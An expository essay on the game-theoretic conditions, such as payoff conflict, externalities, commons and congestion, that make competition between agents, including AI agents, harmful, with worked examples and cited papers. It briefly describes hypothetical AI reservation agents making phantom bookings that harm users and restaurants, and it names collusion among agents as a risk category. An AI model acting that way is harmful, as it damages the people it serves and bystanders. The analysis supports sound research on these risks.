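# Structural conditions that make competition between agents harmful

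## What makes a competitive equilibrium harmful

Agents compete when each pursues its own objective and the result for each depends on what the others do. The agents may be people, firms, states, or computer programs that act for any of these. Competition can benefit everyone concerned, as when bakers competing for customers sell bread for not much more than it costs to make. It can also leave everyone worse off, as when fishing crews race for the last of a stock. These cases differ in the interaction itself, even if the bakers are no kinder or cleverer than the crews. The relevant properties of an interaction are its structural conditions: what each agent earns from a given choice, how much of a resource there is, and who bears the losses. Game theory is usually used to describe them.

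In its simplest form, a game has a set of players N and, for each player i, a set of actions Aᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ. Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes this as G = (N, {Aᵢ}, {uᵢ}) in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. The payoff is a number that measures how well player i does, and it depends on every player's action. An equilibrium (strictly, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing its own action alone. This definition requires an equilibrium to be stable, but not to be good for any player.

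Two common standards for judging an equilibrium are Pareto efficiency and welfare. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Outcomes that no other outcome dominates are Pareto-efficient, and together they form the Pareto frontier. Welfare is the sum of the payoffs of a stated set of parties. It is a cruder standard because it lets one party's gain outweigh another's loss, but it can rank any two outcomes, which Pareto dominance cannot always do. The price of anarchy is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves the best attainable welfare.

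An externality is an effect of one agent's choice on others for which the agent neither pays nor is paid. A social dilemma is a game in which each agent can gain by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing populations of AI agents, gives a formal version in which some player can gain by deviating from the combination of actions with the highest welfare, so the best outcome is not an equilibrium. The paper treats this as the general condition of mixed-motive games, where interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

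An example in *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that the same payoffs can support both a good equilibrium and a bad one. Two firms must each pick a format in which their negotiating agents will talk. If both pick free-form language, the payoffs are (5, 3). If both pick a structured format, they are (3, 5), and if the firms pick different formats, each gets −2. The firms prefer different formats, but both matching outcomes are equilibria and reach the highest possible total, 8. In a third equilibrium, each firm randomises, picking its preferred format with probability 7/12. Their choices then differ slightly more than half the time, and the expected total drops to 11/6, so the price of anarchy (8 divided by 11/6) is about 4.4.

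In these games every player moves once. To cover agents that act over time, researchers use the Markov game, which extends the standard model of a single learning agent, the Markov decision process. In that model, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. In a Markov game, several agents act at once, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on all their actions. An equilibrium is a set of policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Garrido-Merchán stresses that an agent that treats the others as part of its environment faces an ordinary Markov decision process only while their policies stay fixed. Once they learn too, the way its environment responds to its actions changes. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue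 in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the dominant methods of AI research assume an environment that does not change in this way.

### Competition that wastes nothing

The natural baseline is the first welfare theorem, which economists proved in its modern form in the early 1950s. It concerns an economy in which households buy the bundle of goods they like best among those they can afford, firms choose their most profitable production plan, and supply equals demand. Such an equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if markets are complete (everything people care about has a market and a public price), everyone takes prices as given because nobody can move them, and there are no externalities. Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, treats the absence of externalities as part of market completeness, so that a person's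 utility depends only on what that person bought, and what a firm can produce does not depend on anyone else's decisions. Textbook versions usually add full information as a condition.

The proof follows *Advanced Microeconomics* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Rome Tor Vergata. Suppose some other allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new bundle must cost more than their wealth, or they would have bought it already. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least their wealth, provided that people always want a little more of something. The new allocation therefore costs more than all the wealth in the economy. But firms already earn as much as they can at equilibrium prices, so no feasible production plan covers the difference, and the better allocation cannot exist.

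The step "they would have bought it already" works only if the thing was for sale. The argument also requires that people care only about their own bundle, so that others affect them only through prices. In a game, payoffs depend directly on what the others do, so the argument fails. Losing to a rival does not by itself violate any of these conditions. A baker whose customers leave for a cheaper shop is worse off, but the loss comes through prices, and the customers gain.

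Any inefficiency in a market economy must therefore come from the failure of one of these conditions, and most of the harmful structures are examples of such failures. A shared resource that anyone may use for free is a missing market. A cost imposed on bystanders is an externality. Spending to win a fixed prize is also an externality, because each competitor's spending lowers the others' chances and nobody compensates them. Arrow called the assumption of universal markets invalid in the real world because most transactions about the future have no market today.

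Even when every condition holds, the theorem does not address who gets what. In the extreme case given in *General equilibrium in a pure exchange economy* (Autor 2025), one person gets everything, and the allocation is still efficient because any change would make that person worse off.

### Who bears the harm

A competitive equilibrium can be harmful in three senses, and arguments go wrong when they switch between them. It may be worse for the competitors themselves than another outcome they could have reached. It may harm outsiders, who take no part in the competition and whose losses the competitors ignore. Or it may leave one group worse off even though total welfare is acceptable, or even the highest attainable. How to measure the gap between groups is a question about inequality.

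Competitors' interests can conflict with those of the people their competition affects. When firms end a price war, they do better by their own standards, but their customers do worse. Competition can also harm both groups at once. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Tables stand empty while hundreds of people cannot dine. Every system does what its designers specified, but the result harms the systems' own users, the restaurants, and presumably anyone who telephoned for a table.

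### Two firms choose their agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a case where the competitors harm themselves. Two firms will have AI agents bargain over a contract, and the game is the firms' earlier choice of which agents to deploy. Firm 1 chooses between an expensive model, E1, and a cheap one, C1. Firm 2 chooses between E2 and C2 and also decides whether to switch on a tool that supplies market prices. The table lists firm 1's payoff first.

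| Firm 2's choice | Firm 1 picks E1 | Firm 1 picks C1 |
|---|---|---|
| **E2, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **C2, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **E2, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **C2, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 does better with the cheap model in every row (4.84 against 3.91, 4.62 against 3.41, 4.05 against 2.82, and 3.90 against 2.51). Firm 2 does best with the cheap model plus the tool in both columns. It gets 5.04 against a next-best 4.81 if firm 1 bought the expensive model, and 3.90 against 3.85 if firm 1 bought the cheap one. These choices are strictly dominant, meaning that each is best whatever the other firm does, so the only equilibrium is the one where the firms get (3.90, 3.90). Both would have done better with expensive models and no tool, which would have given them (3.91, 4.23).

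Each firm receives a share of a joint surplus and pays for its own agent. Upgrading costs firm 1 an extra 2.40. If firm 2 also runs its expensive model without the tool, the upgrade raises the joint surplus by 3.45, so the pair gains about 1.05. But firm 1 receives only 1.46 of the increase and ends up 0.93 poorer. The other 1.99 goes to firm 2, which pays nothing for it. This benefit to firm 2 is a positive externality, and firm 1 supplies too little of it.

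The tool costs 0.91 but adds only 0.24 to the surplus, a net waste of 0.67. Firm 2 still uses it because doing so shifts about eight percentage points of the surplus from firm 1 to firm 2. When both firms run cheap models, firm 2 gains 0.05 from the tool and firm 1 loses 0.72.

By the Pareto criterion, the case that the equilibrium is harmful is weak, because firm 1 would gain only 0.01 from the better outcome. The welfare criterion compares the equilibrium with a different outcome, in which the firms use cheap models and no tool. Total welfare there is 8.47, compared with 7.80 at the equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is about 1.09. The firms would reach this outcome if a platform banned the tool, but it does not Pareto-dominate the equilibrium, because firm 2 would be 0.05 worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the parameters themselves, so the example shows that sensible design choices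 can together produce a bad result, but not how often they do.

The sums also depend on whose payoffs they include. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the 0.91 as compute and engineering expense, resources that are gone once spent. If it were a licence fee instead, a vendor would receive it, and a total that included the vendor would rise by 0.24 when firm 2 switched the tool on. They recognise the general problem and suggest modelling tool providers as players when an intervention affects them significantly.

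### Earlier statements and a current classification

Computer scientists encountered this question long before language models could negotiate. In *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents*, Jensen and Lesser (2002) observed that designers of multi-agent systems rely on a "local improvement assumption" that if one agent does better and the others' performance stays the same, the system does better. This is necessarily true when system performance is the sum of the agents' performances, but the others' performance seldom stays the same when one agent improves.

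In one example, a processor has a capacity of 100 units, and each agent using it takes up 2 units in switching overhead. Ten agents leave 80 units for useful work, or 8 each, which is exactly what each needs. An eleventh agent reduces the useful total to 78. If all eleven share equally, the newcomer gains about 7.1 units and the other ten lose about 9.1 in total.

Jensen and Lesser called this kind of outcome a social pathology and described four types. One is the tragedy of the commons, of which the processor is an example. In lock-in, agents gain by conforming, and the population loses diversity it may need later. In cycling, as in an arms race, each agent responds to the others' moves, and all of them spend resources only to end up where they began. In blocking, an agent that occupies a role keeps out a better arrangement. The only sure way they saw to prevent all four is to make the agents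 independent of one another, which would also remove the reason for having several agents.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) later addressed the same subject in terms of missed gains, defining a cooperation problem as one where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest current classification, which separates miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

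Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are old, and the researchers expect better communication and reasoning to reduce such failures.

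They do not expect the same of conflict, which they define broadly as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. The agent-design equilibrium meets this definition even though it involves no fighting. Greater capability may make this kind of conflict worse, because each agent's objective is in tension with the common good and a more capable agent pursues its objective more effectively.

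Collusion is cooperation between agents whom others would rather see compete, as when sellers jointly keep prices up. Arrow also explains cartels structurally. Sellers can bargain with one another cheaply, but bargaining between sellers and consumers is expensive, so the deals that would break the cartel never happen.

Conflict is the case where competitors harm themselves, and collusion is one way they can harm outsiders. A factory can also harm outsiders by polluting a river, without colluding with anyone. An unequal division may be Pareto efficient and so not count as a failure; Hammond and colleagues list "agentic inequality" under ethics instead.

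### What "correlated objectives" can mean

Discussions of competing AI agents often focus on whether the agents' objectives are "correlated", a word with at least three uses. One is payoff correlation, the extent to which outcomes good for one agent tend to be good for the other, which runs from −1 for pure conflict to +1 for common interest.

Having the same goal can mean wanting the same scarce thing. Hammond and colleagues call objectives symmetric when two agents each want a single prize, and identical when team-mates win or lose together. If exactly one of two contenders must win, their payoff correlation is −1, even though "symmetric" sounds like agreement.

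Correlated choices can also mean that the agents act alike because they run on the same model, learned from the same data or react to the same signal. Agents whose choices are correlated in this sense may or may not want the same things.

Two booking assistants trying to book the last table at eight o'clock have opposed payoffs, because only one can get it. If they share a model, they may well send their requests in the same second, and they would serve their users better by trying different restaurants. The two driving models, in contrast, had a common interest but made clashing choices, and acting alike would have saved the drivers.

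## How far the agents' payoffs conflict

The two booking assistants competing for the last table have completely opposed payoffs, and teammates who win or lose together have identical payoffs. Most interactions fall in between. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the payoff table, agent 1's payoff comes first.

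| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection is strictly dominant, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, where the two agents' payoffs total 2. Mutual cooperation would give a total of 6, so the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total, is 3.

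Payoff correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over the possible outcomes, weighted equally. In the table, read row by row, agent 1 earns 3, 0, 5 and 1, and agent 2 earns 3, 5, 0 and 1. Both average 2.25. Multiplying the two agents' deviations from this average in each outcome and adding the products gives 0.5625 − 6.1875 − 6.1875 + 1.5625 = −10.25. Each agent's squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69. The correlation is negative because of the two outcomes in which one agent exploits the other. In the other two, the agents do well together or badly together, which brings the correlation closer to zero.

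### Common interest and conflict

Any two-player game can be written as the sum of a game of pure common interest and a game of pure conflict. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) credits this split to Kalai and Kalai. The common-interest part gives each agent the average of the two payoffs, (u₁ + u₂)/2. The conflict part gives agent 1 half the difference, (u₁ − u₂)/2, and gives agent 2 the negative of that amount.

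| Choices (agent 1, agent 2) | Payoffs | Common-interest part, for each | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

If the agents played only the common-interest part, they would both cooperate, because defecting would lower an agent's payoff by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. In the conflict part, defecting raises the agent's payoff by 2.5 either way. The temptation to defect in the original game is the sum of these effects, 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the conflict part outweighs the agents' common interest in cooperating.

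In a symmetric game like this one, the correlation equals the variance of the common-interest part minus the variance of the conflict part, divided by the sum of the two variances. The squared deviations add up to 2.25 for common interest and 12.5 for conflict, so conflict accounts for about 85% of the variation in payoffs. Splitting payoffs into these parts requires a common unit, though. Recording agent 2's payoffs in cents and agent 1's in dollars would change both parts but not the correlation.

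### More conflict does not mean more harm

Zero-sum games show that the correlation doesn't measure how dangerous competition is. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins a penny from the other if the sides match and loses a penny if they don't. The correlation is −1, but the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so the players can't reduce their joint welfare, however they play.

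In a stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. The four outcomes are therefore (4, 4), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), and the correlation between the hunters' payoffs is 0.75/4.75, or about +0.16. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium. So is hunting hares separately, because a hunter who switched alone would drop from 3 to 1. The hare equilibrium gives a total of 6 instead of 8, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. The hunters can end up in it if each doubts that the other will hunt the stag, even though neither can gain by exploiting the other.

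So the game with the most conflict loses no welfare, while the one with slightly aligned payoffs can lose a quarter of its attainable welfare. Harm depends on where the equilibria lie and how good the payoffs are there, and a single correlation coefficient doesn't separate these two factors. Whether payoff correlation affects what learning agents settle into is a separate, experimental question.

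### What moves the agents and what does not

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives a way to separate the part of an agent's payoff that affects its choices from the part that doesn't. An equilibrium depends only on what each agent would gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Adding an amount that depends only on the other agents' choices to an agent's payoff therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged, because the agent receives that amount whatever it does. Games that differ only in this way are strategically equivalent.

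To isolate this amount, Candogan and colleagues fix the others' choices and average the agent's payoff over its own actions. The average is the nonstrategic part of the payoff. In symbols, agent i with hᵢ actions has the nonstrategic payoff

Nᵢ(a₋ᵢ) = (1/hᵢ) Σ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the others' choices and the sum runs over i's own actions aᵢ. What remains sums to zero over the agent's actions and contains all of its incentives.

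In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator can earn 3 or 5, an average of 4. Facing a defector it can earn 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. The remainder is −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting against a cooperator, and −0.5 and +0.5 against a defector. Adding up both agents' payoffs gives these totals:

| Outcome | Nonstrategic part | Remainder | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8 | −2 | 6 |
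| One defects | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without the nonstrategic part of the game, the agents would have exactly the same reasons to defect, but mutual defection would have the highest welfare, so the game would not be a dilemma. The equilibrium of the original game is bad entirely because the nonstrategic part falls from 8 to 1 as the agents move from cooperation to defection.

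When agent 1 switches from cooperating to defecting, it lowers agent 2's nonstrategic payoff from 4 to 0.5. This loss of 3.5 is the externality. It is not part of agent 1's payoff, and agent 2 cannot avoid it by choosing differently. The 3.5 is an average, since agent 2 loses 3 if it is cooperating and 4 if it is defecting. The 0.5 difference from the average in each case belongs to the remainder because it depends on agent 2's own choice.

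Candogan and colleagues show that changing only the nonstrategic part of a game can make its equilibria coincide with its Pareto-efficient outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the payoffs could be changed so that each agent gets 0 if both cooperate, 2 if exactly one defects, and 3 if both defect. An agent still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so the incentives are the same. But mutual defection is now the best outcome for both agents, the payoff correlation rises from −0.69 to +1, and the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 1.

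### Potential and harmonic parts

Candogan and colleagues then divide the remainder into two parts. They draw each outcome as a point, link any two outcomes that differ only in one agent's choice, and label the link with what that agent gains by switching. In some games, the gains around every closed loop add up to zero. Each outcome then has a number, called its potential, which changes by exactly the amount an agent gains or loses when it switches.

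The prisoner's dilemma is such a game. Starting from mutual cooperation, agent 1 gains 2 by defecting, and agent 2 then gains 1 by doing the same. If agent 1 goes back to cooperating, it loses 1, and agent 2 then loses 2 by also going back. These gains and losses sum to zero. The heights are 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one agent defects and 3 for mutual defection, which are the payoffs in the common-interest version above. Whenever either agent switches, its gain or loss equals the change in height, and mutual defection has the greatest height.

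In matching pennies, whichever player is losing can gain 2 by turning their coin over, which gives the other a reason to do the same. After four turns the coins are back where they started, and the gains add up to 8. No potential function can represent these gains, because it would have to rise with every turn and still end at its starting value. Candogan and colleagues call the part of a game made up of such cycles its harmonic part. A game with only potential and nonstrategic parts always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A game with only harmonic and nonstrategic parts almost never has one, but it is always an equilibrium for every player to choose among all their actions with equal probability.

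For two agents with the same number of actions, the harmonic part is half the difference between their normalised payoffs (the remainders above), minus a correction that keeps it normalised. In the prisoner's dilemma, when one agent cooperates and the other defects, half the difference has a magnitude of 0.75. The correction is equal to it, so the harmonic part is zero.

This result differs from the earlier split, in which conflict made up 85% of the variation, because the two calculations measure different things. Half the difference in raw payoffs measures who ends up richer. The harmonic part measures only the conflict that keeps agents reacting to one another without ever settling, and the agents in a prisoner's dilemma settle at once. Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, is also hard to classify. Hwang and Rey-Bellet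 show that with three or more firms and a linear demand curve, the game is strategically equivalent both to a common-interest game and to a zero-sum game, so the firms' incentives alone do not determine whether they are partners or opponents.

The decomposition also depends on how the modeller writes the game down. *Decomposition of Games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2020) shows this with matching pennies, which is purely harmonic. Listing one player's second action twice under different names adds potential and nonstrategic parts, even though the situation is unchanged. Doubling one player's payoffs also adds a potential part. In the prisoner's dilemma, listing defection twice for each agent changes the nonstrategic payoffs to 4.33 and 0.67, raises the externality from 3.5 to 3.67, and moves the payoff correlation from −0.69 to −0.62. The paper restores consistency by weighting the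 actions so that duplicates share the weight of the original, but someone still has to choose the weights. In a real system, the modeller decides what counts as a separate action, so I expect the signs of these numbers to be more reliable than their exact values.

### How much regard for others would repair a game

The price of anarchy measures how much the agents lose, and the decompositions locate the source of the loss. Neither measures how far the agents' incentives would have to change for the loss to disappear. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, address this by supposing that each agent cares about total welfare as well as its own payoff. Agent i then maximises

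uᵢ + αW,

where W is the sum of all the agents' payoffs and α is the weight on it. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest welfare becomes an equilibrium without randomising.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if each agent adds α times the pair's total payoff to its own, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperation at 3 + 6α and defection at 5 + 5α. Cooperation is at least as good once α reaches 2, so the selfishness level is 2. Apt and Schäfer also get this number from the "appeal factor", the deviating agent's gain divided by the resulting loss of welfare. Defection raises the agent's own payoff by 2 and lowers the pair's total by 1. A deviation is hard to discourage if it gains the agent a lot and reduces total welfare only a little, because an agent that cares about the total then has little reason to hold back.

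Under the formula, a larger group can lower the selfishness level in one game and raise it in another that looks similar. In one many-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator gives up c and provides a benefit b to every other player. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which for b = 2 and c = 1 falls from 1 with two players to 1/17 with ten. In a public goods game, a central authority multiplies all contributions by k and divides the result equally. The level is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1) as long as k is no larger than n, and for k = 2 it rises from 0 with two players to 0.8 with ten. A larger group makes cooperation easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma because each cooperator helps more people, while in the public goods game it only reduces the share of a contribution that returns to the contributor.

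Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is infinite in three classic models of competition. One is a tragedy of the commons in which each agent takes a fraction xᵢ of a resource and earns xᵢ(1 − X), where X is the total taken (or nothing if X exceeds 1). Welfare is X(1 − X), which is highest when X is one half. Suppose two agents take a quarter each, and one of them raises its take to 0.26. It gains 0.0024 while welfare falls by 0.0001, an appeal factor of 24. If it takes 0.251 instead, the factor is 249. As the increase gets smaller, the welfare loss shrinks faster than the agent's gain, so no finite α deters every small increase. The same algebra applies to Cournot competition. In Bertrand competition, where the firm with the lower price takes the whole market, a firm that slightly undercuts its rival captures the rival's half of the profit, while total profit barely falls.

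The selfishness level of the commons is infinite because the measure requires the exact optimum, even though the agents can come close to it. With no regard for each other, the two users each take a third of the resource in equilibrium, and welfare is 89% of the maximum. With α = 2, each takes 3/11 in equilibrium, and welfare is over 99% of the maximum. If the agents could take only whole hundredths of the resource, the selfishness level would be 24.

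Apt and Schäfer's measure also requires only that some equilibrium be optimal. The stag hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because hunting the stag together is already an optimal equilibrium, even though the game has a worse one. The measure does not reflect the size of the loss either. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can have any positive selfishness level together with any ratio above 1 between the best attainable welfare and the welfare of the best equilibrium.

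### Sharing rewards

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask for more than a single good equilibrium. They want cooperation to be dominant, so that each agent cooperates whatever it expects of the others. Their agents do not need to care about anyone. They sign a contract under which each keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i ends up with

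rᵢ′ = s·rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ.

The self-interest level s* is the largest share s of their own payoffs that agents can keep while cooperation is still their best choice, though at exactly s* they may be indifferent. With n agents, s* lies between 1/n and 1. When s = 1/n, every agent receives an equal part of the total payoff and does best by making that total as large as possible. A high s* means that a little sharing is enough to make cooperation the best choice.

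Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. An agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if s is below 0.6. Facing a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if s is below 0.8. Both conditions hold when s is below 0.6, so s* = 0.6. This matches the selfishness level of 2, because an agent that maximises u₁ + 2(u₁ + u₂) weights the two payoffs 3 to 2, the same ratio as 60% to 40%.

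Equal sharing can make agents give up more of their payoffs than necessary if an agent's choices affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives away 3. If the cooperator's gift is split between both other players, s* is 3/5. If it all goes to the next player in a ring, s* is still 3/5, but each player can keep 3/4 by sharing only with the neighbour whose choice affects them. The general self-interest level is the largest share that the agent keeping least can retain when such tailored contracts are allowed. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the equal-sharing formula to games that unfold over time, estimating the level by training agents in the Melting Pot environments.

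Some stag hunts fall outside this measure. Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which one more cooperator always raises welfare. Their stag hunt meets this condition and has a self-interest level of 2/3. With the payoffs used earlier, however, a hunter who goes after the stag alone lowers the total from 6 to 4. Even if these hunters split everything equally, both hunting hares remains an equilibrium, because each gets 3 and would get only 2 if one of them switched to the stag. The hunters then want the same outcome, but sharing rewards does not make either one confident that the other will hunt the stag.

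A low self-interest level also does not imply a large loss. Suppose mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma paid 2.4 each instead of 1. The price of anarchy would fall from 3 to 1.25, so the equilibrium would be much less harmful. But cooperating against a defector would require 5(1 − s) to exceed 2.4, so s* would fall from 0.6 to 0.52, and the agents would have to share more to escape a smaller loss. The selfishness level would stay at 2. The contract also assumes that agents can transfer rewards, that they value them equally, and that they can be held to the agreement.

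Both measures include only the players' welfare. In Apt and Schäfer's Cournot game, W is the sum of the firms' profits, and the "social optimum" is the output that a monopolist would choose, at a higher price than in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms cared enough about each other's profits to reach it, they would act as a cartel, so their customers benefit from the game's infinite selfishness level.

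## Scarce resources that every agent can draw on

In Apt and Schäfer's commons game, an agent that takes xᵢ of the shared resource earns xᵢ(1 − X), where X is the total taken by all agents. Each unit is therefore worth less as the total rises. In equilibrium, two users together keep 89% of the attainable value, and larger groups keep far less.

To see why, let Y be the amount everyone except agent i takes. Agent i earns xᵢ(1 − xᵢ − Y). Setting the derivative with respect to xᵢ to zero gives 1 − 2xᵢ − Y = 0, so the agent's best choice is xᵢ = (1 − Y)/2, half of what the others leave. Since X = xᵢ + Y, this condition is equivalent to xᵢ = 1 − X. The right-hand side is the same for every agent, so all n agents take the same amount x. Then x = 1 − nx, which gives x = 1/(n + 1).

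In equilibrium, the agents together take n/(n + 1) of the resource, each unit is worth 1/(n + 1), and their joint payoff is n/(n + 1)². The highest joint payoff they could get is 1/4, by taking half the resource, so the equilibrium payoff is a fraction 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum.

| Users | Each takes | Total taken | Share of attainable value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 89% |
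| 5 | 1/6 | 83% | 56% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 91% | 33% |
| 100 | 1/101 | 99% | 4% |

The game also has worse equilibria. If payoffs stay at zero once the resource is exhausted, an agent earns nothing whatever it does when the others take all of it, so it has no reason to hold back. These equilibria disappear if overuse harms the agents even slightly. The table shows the only equilibrium in which any agent earns anything.

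### The number of users

An agent that takes slightly more earns 1 − X per extra unit but reduces the value of the units already taken by a total of X per extra unit, and it bears only xᵢ of that loss. In equilibrium with two users, the taker gains 1/3 per extra unit, loses 1/3 on the units it already has, and makes the other user lose 1/3. With ten users, the taker gains 1/11 and loses 1/11, while the other nine together lose 9/11. The agents in the larger group are no greedier, since every agent in both groups takes half of what the others leave. The number of users is a structural condition because it determines what share of the loss falls on the agent that causes it.

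An agent doesn't benefit from holding back alone. Suppose one of two users takes 1/4, which is half of the total use that would be best for the pair. The other user does best by taking 3/8. The restrained user then earns 0.094 instead of 0.111, while the other earns 0.141. The pair's combined earnings rise slightly, but the other user gets all of the gain.

Agents count as separate users only if they decide independently how much to take. If one company runs five agents and chooses their combined take, they count as one user. But the company may do better by letting them compete with each other. Suppose two principals (the parties that agents act for) share a resource, and each can field one agent or two independent ones. The equilibrium formula gives these payoffs, with principal 1's listed first.

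| | Principal 2 fields one | Principal 2 fields two |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 fields one** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.063, 0.125 |
| **Principal 1 fields two** | 0.125, 0.063 | 0.080, 0.080 |

Fielding two agents rather than one is strictly dominant for each principal, but when both do it, both end up poorer. A principal gains from the second agent because two agents that ignore each other's losses claim more of the resource than one would, and the rival responds by claiming less. A principal could get the same effect from one agent if it could commit that agent to claiming more. But where copies of an agent cost almost nothing, competitors choose how many agents use the resource, and their incentives lead them to choose too many.

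### Congestion

Roads are the classic case of a resource that gets slower with use. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same towns. In the modern version, one road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. There are so many drivers that no single driver noticeably affects the delay. The second road is never slower than the first, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour driving.

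The average travel time is x·x + (1 − x)·1, which is lowest when x is one half. Half the drivers then need an hour and half need thirty minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is 4/3. This split also Pareto-dominates the equilibrium, because the drivers on the slow road are no worse off and the others save half an hour. It isn't stable, since each driver on the slow road could save almost half an hour by switching.

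This is the commons game again. A driver on the variable road saves 1 − x hours compared with the fixed road, so the drivers' total saving is x(1 − x), with a maximum of 1/4. With a very large number of drivers, the saving falls to zero, as in the table's last column. The equilibrium therefore looks mild or disastrous depending on the measure, because travel time is only a third above its minimum but drivers gain nothing from having the variable road.

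*How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) proved that if the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, the worst possible ratio on a road network of any size is 4/3. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses later found a short proof. In it, the delay on a road with traffic f is af + b, and f* is the traffic on that road in the best arrangement.

1. Freeze every road's delay at its equilibrium value. All drivers are already on their fastest routes, so rearranging them into the best pattern cannot reduce the total time at these frozen delays.
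2. The frozen delays overstate the true cost of the best pattern on any road by at most a(f − f*)f*. The numbers f − f* and f* add up to f, so their product is at most f²/4. The overstatement is therefore at most a quarter of the time that drivers spend on that road in equilibrium.
3. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is then no more than the best total, which gives 4/3.

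The bound depends on delays rising gently. If the variable road takes x⁴ hours instead, everyone still uses it in equilibrium and spends an hour travelling, but the lowest possible average travel time falls to about 28 minutes, so the ratio is 2.15. Traffic engineers commonly use a fourth-power formula for real roads. With still higher powers, the ratio grows without limit. Many roads and computer systems have delays like these, which stay close to zero until the system is nearly full and then rise sharply.

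Adding capacity can also make congestion worse. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which drivers travel from a start to a destination through either town A or town B. On the route through A, the first leg takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it, and the second takes one hour. On the route through B, the first leg takes one hour and the second takes x. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes an hour and a half.

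Now a new road connects A to B and takes no time to travel. A driver can use both variable legs and avoid both one-hour legs. The first driver to try this needs only an hour. But the variable legs are never slower than the fixed ones, so everyone follows, both legs fill up, and the trip takes two hours. Nobody can gain by going back to an old route, because those now take two hours as well, but every driver would be better off if the new road closed. A toll can have the same effect as closing it.

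### Queues and living stocks

In the commons game and the road networks, past overuse has no effect on present conditions. Overuse of real resources does have lasting effects, which differ from one resource to another. For example, if a server can handle 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive each minute for ten minutes, a backlog of 200 builds up. When arrivals fall to 80 a minute, the server clears the backlog in another ten minutes. Users have lost time, but the server's capacity is unchanged.

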